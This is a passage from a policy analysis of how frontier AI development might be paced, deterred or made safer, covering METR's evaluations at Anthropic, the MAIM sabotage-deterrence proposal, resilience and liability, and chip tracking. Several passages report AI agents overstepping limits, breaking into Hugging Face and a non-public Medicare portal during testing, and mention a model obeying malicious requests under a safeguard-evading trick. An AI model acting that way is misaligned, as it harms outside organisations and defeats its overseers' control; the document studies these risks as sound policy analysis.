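Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting work with employee-like access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Sizov (2026) describes the terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

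METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which began before this arrangement, shows some of what outsiders can achieve. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The public learned of this only because METR had read both versions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is a real difficulty, because the facts that would let the public judge a company's pace may also help its competitors. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from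 that study, but the narrower terms announced in October should allow METR to publish more.

Anthropic has also adopted a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research on future capabilities, though they may use it for safety and security work. The company also postponed its next pre-training run from November to at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

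The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House is considering some. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could make a later limit on the pace of development easier to enforce, but they do not themselves slow development.

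| Measure | Voluntary practice, December 2026 | Amodei's proposal for US law |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic only | Every frontier company |
| Wait before a new model helps improve the next | 14 days, Anthropic only | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Outside checks on models and safeguards | Independent audits promised by the accord's six signatories | Mandatory testing, with power to block training or release |

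Congress has enacted none of the proposals in the last column. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's more detailed second essay has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

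### Whether developers would use the time well

A delay helps only if safety researchers make progress during it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period should also help by giving safety teams access to the strongest model before capability teams.

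Companies have already tried short delays. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Anthropic used its delay to move staff from capabilities to safety and security, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a company can make good use of a few weeks. But the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were, and patching software is much easier than aligning a model. It is less clear whether alignment research can make enough progress in a year or two.

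The length of the delay matters too. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which he considers almost worthless. Six of Amodei's 60-to-90-day waits add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits because they assume that research stops during each wait, but the previous model can continue it.

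The longer wait would also be harder to sustain. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the delays could erase their lead if Chinese companies did not wait too. He therefore wants tighter export controls alongside pacing. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be about as long as a company under competitive pressure will accept alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, links the gap between 14 and 60 days to investors' demands.

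### What accumulates during a delay

Critics of slowing down also warn of an "overhang". If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, the first training run after the delay could produce a sudden leap in capability.

If a law froze the size of training runs for a year, a developer could afterwards train as if it had about ten times as much compute as before. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI sites have been doubling in computing power every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At these combined rates, the increase would be about 1.8 times after a 90-day freeze and about 1.3 times after six weeks.

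Those numbers make the objection serious for a long freeze and minor for a short delay. Even a long freeze would not make the model trained at the end of the year more powerful, because without the freeze the developer would have had the same chips and ideas just as soon and used them as they arrived. But the freeze would remove the models in between, and with them the chance to find a fault at three times the compute before anyone trains at ten times. By Amodei's own argument that loss matters, because he expects researchers to learn about alignment mainly by studying current models.

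If regulators raise the limit in steps as safety improves, they avoid most of the problem of developers using a year's stored-up progress all at once. The waiting period restricts only what a new model may be used for, so it does not leave chips idle. It also slows the accumulation of ideas, which a cap on training would not do. If most of the recent acceleration comes from AI assistance, as METR believes, companies could keep improving their methods with existing models throughout a training freeze. Even so, staff can prepare experiments during a wait and run them all on the day it ends, which would recover some of the lost time.

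### Who sets the pace

A company that proposes rules for its own industry invites suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown could benefit the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage" does little to ease that suspicion.

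In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a similar complaint about the evaluators. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which counts in its favour, but it could do nothing if Anthropic ignored the finding.

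Amodei's proposed law would answer much of Karpf's objection. Its costs would fall on frontier companies, including his own, and outsiders could block Anthropic's training runs. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that would require evaluators with no financial ties to the company they evaluate, and a system for assigning them so that companies could not pick a lenient one. Anthropic's voluntary scheme also calls for evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially, but Anthropic chooses them, decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and can end the 14-day wait when it likes. Karpf's objection is therefore more a reason for Congress to set the limits and a public agency to enforce them than a reason to let every company go as fast as it can.

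## The case for keeping a national lead and deterring rivals

Amodei wants American companies to slow down without giving up their lead over China. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that if they slow down by more than the size of that lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead. A third group sees the lead itself as the main safeguard, and wants one country or alliance to use compute controls without waiting for a treaty.

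US policy already leans toward keeping a national lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American worries about AI misuse in general turned into worries about China. Washington sought to help its own companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) while slowing China down, and in October 2022 it unilaterally imposed sweeping export controls.

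### What a lead could pay for

If American developers were 18 months ahead of their nearest Chinese rival, they could spend a year testing and securing their models and still be six months ahead, even if the rival never slowed. They could do this without inspecting Chinese data centres or relying on Chinese promises. If their lead were only a few weeks, a year of testing would put them behind unless the rival also slowed.

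Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses this argument to call for tighter export controls. It warns that near-parity would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Those figures are good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but they don't show that American companies could control a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes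 with these developers, so the controls would help its business.

A country with a larger lead can delay longer before rivals catch up. Amodei's longer waits could add up to 12 to 18 months, which would use up the present American lead but probably not the larger one Anthropic hopes for.

A lead measured in months is also gone once a country has used it up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is compute, which could rebuild the lead. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company's research is therefore about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The American company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety,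 security and customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the advantage to compound, because more compute also allows more experiments.

The ratio between countries overstates the margin, since individual companies build frontier models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to pool its chips so that at least one of its developers can nearly match the Americans. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls it hubris to believe that the United States can "lock in" its advantage. Parrack also assumes that export controls will keep working. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

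A national lead doesn't help if China can copy the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level withstands the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They doubt that any company could reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while theft remains this easy, and sees slowing down as a way to gain time for better security. So the United States would have to use the first part of its lead to improve security in order to keep the rest.

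Nothing obliges the leader to use any of its lead to improve safety. An American company that is a year ahead of China may be only a month ahead of another American company, so it is under about as much pressure to hurry as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI never gave its superintelligence alignment team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. The pauses and the 14-day wait of 2026 are counterexamples, but they are short and followed a summer of alarming incidents. Some who value the lead don't want to give up any of it, as in Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). The evidence is too limited to show how often leaders choose speed over safety, but it gives little reason to expect a company to give up a whole year's lead unless a government forces it to.

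### A national project

A government could take charge of AI development itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such a project would gather the country's chips and best researchers, deny chips to rivals, and use AI to speed up AI research. It would aim for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for the country to impose its will on every other state. The government could then stop dangerous AI projects abroad without anyone's consent. It could also slow down its own work without losing ground to a domestic competitor, which is very hard for private companies racing each other.

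Barnett and Scher list seven things that would have to go right: the project must stay ahead, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep its own systems under control, turn better AI into actual dominance, and prevent its leaders from seizing power. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, but a plan that needs this many successes can fail even when each one looks likely.

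Dominance may be the hardest to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI system could give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival many steps behind, but not over a rival just one step behind. Theft, copying and sabotage would tend to keep the gap small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then work out how this changes the incentive to race. In the standard model, a country scores 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races, so it does better by racing whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it adds a risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Only the order of the scores matters, and that order reflects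 their own judgement. With these scores, the case for a national project depends on believing that the other side is already racing, and starting the project would give the other side a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

An alliance might look less threatening than a single superpower. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites. By 2030, one such site might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, so sharing the cost would also be attractive. Belfield sees agreements with adversaries as the last phase.

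A national project spares the leader from having to trust its rivals, but they might go to war if they can't trust the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could make public commitments, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow, or use hardware that prevents certain capabilities. However, an aggressive government could make large sacrifices to look peaceful if it expected to dominate everyone later, and even a sincere one might change its mind or lose office. Patell and Guest conclude that credible promises are difficult if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would abuse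 it. Rivals would therefore be least likely to believe the project's promises when it seemed closest to success.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also starts from national security but rejects the national project. Dan Hendrycks runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They point out that satellites could easily spot a giant government compound in the desert, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They propose instead that states hold one another back through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares attack because the other could still retaliate.

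To deter a rival, a state must first learn whether the rival is only serving customers or attempting something destabilising, such as fully automated AI research on a huge scale. Intelligence agencies could hack the phones and workplace messages of a developer's staff, or recruit insiders.

The state must then be able to stop the project, and the rival must know it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy today. Hackers could corrupt the training data or the weights, make chips fail more often, or disrupt cooling and power. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not realise anyone had interfered. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

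Escalation would follow steps that both sides understand. A state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and then to physical attacks, with wider hostilities as the last step. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities.

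If all this works, each government expects a bid for dominance to fail and does not attempt one. Its rivals then have no reason to attack, and ordinary uses of AI continue. Compute controls play a supporting part by keeping chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which may not respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

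This puts deterrence at odds with the argument for a protected lead, because a country cannot both secure its model weights against rivals and leave the same weights exposed to them. Barnett and Scher observe that deterrence requires security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend protection against well-financed terrorists rather than the most capable governments.

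### Whether the threat would hold

Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack can still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the cost of the war if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of trying. The gain needed to justify a strike therefore rises as retaliation becomes more likely. With D at 100 and I at 1, the gain must exceed 102 when π is one half, and 910 when π is one tenth.

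In the model, the loser of an AGI race has no such second strike. If the winner controls its AGI, it dominates the loser completely, and if it doesn't, both are ruined. The assumption of total dominance is doubtful, but a government that accepted it would think it too dangerous to wait, which makes a threat of sabotage more credible than it might seem. The saboteur also has to act before the project succeeds, so deterrence depends on knowing how far the project has got.

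Progress inside a laboratory is hard to see. Governments can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. A better algorithm may not require any new construction. One state might miss a breakthrough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that another might fire missiles at a data centre in the mistaken belief that the most advanced model was training there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. They call the idea speculative, and it would require the kind of cooperation that deterrence was meant to make unnecessary.

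Sabotage could also start the war that it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between capable states, and that developers could use their own AI systems to strengthen their defences. If cyberattacks stopped working, only physical strikes would be left. States could also threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which Baum and colleagues proposed in 2022, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at runaway speed.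 If they are right, deterrence would be weak for most of the race, and the risk of war would be greatest at the end.

An open race also carries a risk of war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which risk is greater. They expect sabotage to delay progress but not stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until rivals no longer needed large, vulnerable data centres.

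### Accidents at home

A lead over China does not stop an American company from losing control of its own systems. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack, and has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might not slow the country down overall. That is plausible for accidents that force a company to stop and clean up, but less reassuring about a system that nobody can stop.

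Hendrycks and colleagues have an answer to that danger, because a rival could sabotage a reckless project as well as an ambitious one. But foreign spies would have to recognise the danger in time, even though the developer's own staff might have missed it. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that officials in a race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

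### Common ground with treaty advocates

Treaty advocates and supporters of a national lead both want to limit access to advanced chips for countries outside their arrangements. MIRI's draft treaty would normally deny chips to non-members. Belfield would turn today's export controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that accept international safeguards could import the best chips. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states, and also supports safety talks with Chinese experts.

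Advocates of keeping a national lead and of deterring rivals disagree over whether the leading country should ever accept limits itself. Those who want to win the race outright see no reason why it should. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify compliance. But they don't expect the stand-off they describe to last for decades, and hope it will give way to inspections, shared off-switches and eventually a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence. Many treaty advocates want something similar, though MIRI would halt first and demand far more evidence of safety before anyone resumed.

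For those who would eventually bargain, the dispute is largely about when. Waiting might give the United States a bigger lead to bargain with, but it would then have more to give up by accepting limits. China also might not wait. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might respond by moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

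## The case for relying on technical safety and defences instead

Halts, pacing and a protected national lead all depend on controlling who builds frontier models, or how quickly. Critics doubt that such control can last. Chips get smuggled, rivals may refuse a treaty, and a government that has relied on chip controls or a treaty has few other protections once a dangerous model spreads. Some critics would focus on making models safer. Others would protect whatever a model could damage, or hold companies responsible for the harm their products cause. These proposals have different supporters and sometimes conflict.

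### Safer models and the "race to the top"

Technical safety work acts on the cause of the harm. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers because its training rewarded high scores by any means, better training can remove that tendency, and monitoring can stop the agent during the break-in. A developer can start on both without waiting for Congress to legislate or China to agree.

Developers already combine several methods against the worst misuse of AI. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes five: filtering hazardous material out of the training data, using post-training to make the model safer, monitoring how people use it, restricting who has access, and testing it before release.

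A careful company's methods protect the public from other companies' models only if those companies adopt them too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a "race to the top" can lead them to do so. He says that rivals can copy safety techniques once someone publishes them, and that responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes other companies to match them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this a few times. His position gives him an interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

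Relying on technical safety should work best when safety also improves the product. For example, training models on human ratings grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, so competitors copied it willingly. They have much less reason to copy a practice that only costs money, such as holding back a finished model for several months.

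Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows that safety practices can spread between developers, though sometimes slowly. The first version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic hoped other developers would introduce similar policies, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven that have, and credits these policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its policy 17 months after Anthropic. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power of the largest AI site increases more than fivefold in that time.

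Competition can also push the leader to weaken its safety commitments. When Anthropic revised its policy in early 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scaling back its safety commitments under competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls this account oversimplified but not wrong, and adds that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

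Amodei himself no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. He acknowledges that it works better for a company in the lead, but also that a company that gets ahead speeds up the whole field. In June 2026, he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. By September, he was also calling for a slowdown.

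Technical safety could replace the other safeguards if its methods worked on systems far more capable than today's, and if every developer able to build such a system applied them in time. MIRI doubts the first condition because it expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only when a failure would be irreversible. Supporters of pacing are more hopeful about the methods but think researchers need more time. The second condition looks harder to meet voluntarily, since a single careless developer would break it. Attackers can also undo a careful developer's work. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) notes that they can strip the safety training from an open-weight model and then train it for attacks. The race to the top therefore has the least effect on people who intend harm.

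### Resilience instead of restricted access

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, it makes sense to strengthen defences where the harm would occur. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology that people and organisations will adopt gradually, and they want policymakers to focus on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

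They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They argue that such policies can't work for long because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, states can easily afford to train a model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Restricting access also concentrates power in the few organisations that keep it. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), calls nonproliferation brittle because everything depends on one barrier. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could break that barrier, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

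Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a government trying to keep a capability from attackers would soon have to control open models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. MIRI's draft treaty supports this prediction, since it starts with controls on chips and extends to bans on teaching and publishing certain research. MIRI considers these measures worthwhile despite their drawbacks.

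Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. They say nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The concentrated supply of advanced chips is such a bottleneck, though. They are right about people who want to run a copy of an existing model, which takes little hardware, but their argument is weaker for anyone who wants to train a new frontier model.

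Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale beyond human ability, and although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort for hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, many of which are poorly defended.

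Proponents of defences would guard against biological attacks by protecting the steps that come after an attacker gets information from a model. The attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the checks. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

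Saxe goes further and argues that restricting models makes people less safe, because attackers avoid closed models, where companies watch for abuse, while defenders need the best tools. Defenders also far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that countries gain an advantage by managing accidents and misuse well, because AI competition is partly a long race to accumulate benefits after subtracting the losses from both.

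But defenders benefit most if they get new capabilities first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said developers may need to pace AI so that society can "harden". Even a few months of restricted access could therefore be valuable if defenders use the time to strengthen protections.

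Loss of control is harder to fit into this approach. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem, and note that developers can catch it by looking inside a model and by using other AI systems.

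OpenAI's agents are a difficult case for this argument because they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Gradual adoption protects customers from an unreliable product, but not outsiders from a system that can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that releasing open models and encouraging competition would spread power and help defenders, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is sensible for most policies but much less useful for open releases, because they cannot be reversed.

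In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan again emphasise resilience and announce a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to study how institutions can adapt. They call alignment only one part of a broad set of defences and say that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central". They also grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

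They are most willing to reconsider their position when it comes to recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which recursive self-improvement might cause. Two months later, he wrote that people don't have to supervise every task as long as they remain involved at enough points to keep control. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that involvement, so he considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds. Although he does not think such a loop is close, his position on this one issue is similar to that of Amodei and Casar, who also want rules on how companies use AI to build more capable AI.

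Resilience is enough only if defences keep up with attacks wherever a catastrophe is possible, the first serious failure is survivable, and someone pays for the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far, partly because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies is much simpler. This is a real weakness, because the plan's main appeal is that it works through normal policymaking.

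Advocates of governance doubt the other conditions too. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge, and it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody has identified. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

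### Rules on uses and outcomes

Supporters of regulating how AI is used would have medical regulators oversee AI that diagnoses patients and financial regulators oversee AI that makes loans. Courts would award damages for harm, and regulators would use incident reports to find where the rules needed tightening. A small model that hurts people would then get more scrutiny than a large harmless one, whereas under a compute threshold it could get less.

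If a company expects to be held liable for the harm it causes, it will spend money on prevention as long as this costs less than the damages it would otherwise pay. It also knows its own product better than any regulator does. But the incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Insurance could close some of the gap if the law required enough cover and insurers could price the risk, but after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer liability to restrictions imposed in advance, add that victims may struggle to prove what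 caused the harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

The US administration favours rules on how AI is used, but is wary of liability. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. According to PYMNTS, it also says that states should not regulate AI development, although the National Governors Association's *In Summary* notes that general state laws protecting children would remain in force. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomes this light touch because it wants clear rules for innovators and the public. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework is not binding and that it cautions against open-ended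 liability.

That caution undermines the approach. If Congress declines to regulate development in advance, the threat of damages matters more for keeping developers careful, so limiting damages removes much of the remaining pressure on them. Existing law may also be poorly suited to AI. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) quotes a complaint that, without a federal framework, old doctrines on fraud and legal privilege have had to answer questions "they were never designed to answer".

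President Trump restated his opposition to regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but reports differ on one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording and cites White House pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation", which would mainly mean international rules. All three quote him rejecting "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so his objection probably extends to strict domestic rules. He also said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but he announced no new measure.

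The administration does use compute controls against rivals. Business Standard reports that, days before the speech, the administration had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres in several other countries. At home it relies on September's voluntary accord, regulating American developers lightly while trying to preserve the national lead.

Rules on outcomes could be enough if dangerous systems caused small, traceable harms before large ones, and if courts could reach a responsible party with enough money to pay. Those conditions hold for a faulty medical product sold by a large company, but not for a terrorist with a downloaded model or a foreign developer beyond the court's reach. Such rules may also come too late for the gravest risks, as Sastry and colleagues object.

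Incident reporting is the best response to that objection, because near misses inside companies can reveal a problem before a disaster does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't hear about or choose not to cover. They support mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers, as do many people who want much stronger controls. But reporting a near miss prevents the next one only if the developer chooses to act on the report or someone can force the developer to act. The White House would leave that power with existing regulators, which mostly oversee products in their own sectors rather than the training of general-purpose models.

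## Can governments find and control AI chips?

Controls on AI chips work only if governments know where the chips are. This is hard to establish for chips already sold and much easier for chips not yet made.

### Counting new chips and tracing old ones

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few plants make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen factories made sub-14-nanometre chips, the class that includes AI processors, in 2023. Inspectors could also check one company's records against another's. Each H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for example, so a plant that packaged 100,000 of them should have received at least 500,000 stacks. To hide a batch, the plant's managers would need the memory makers to falsify their records too.

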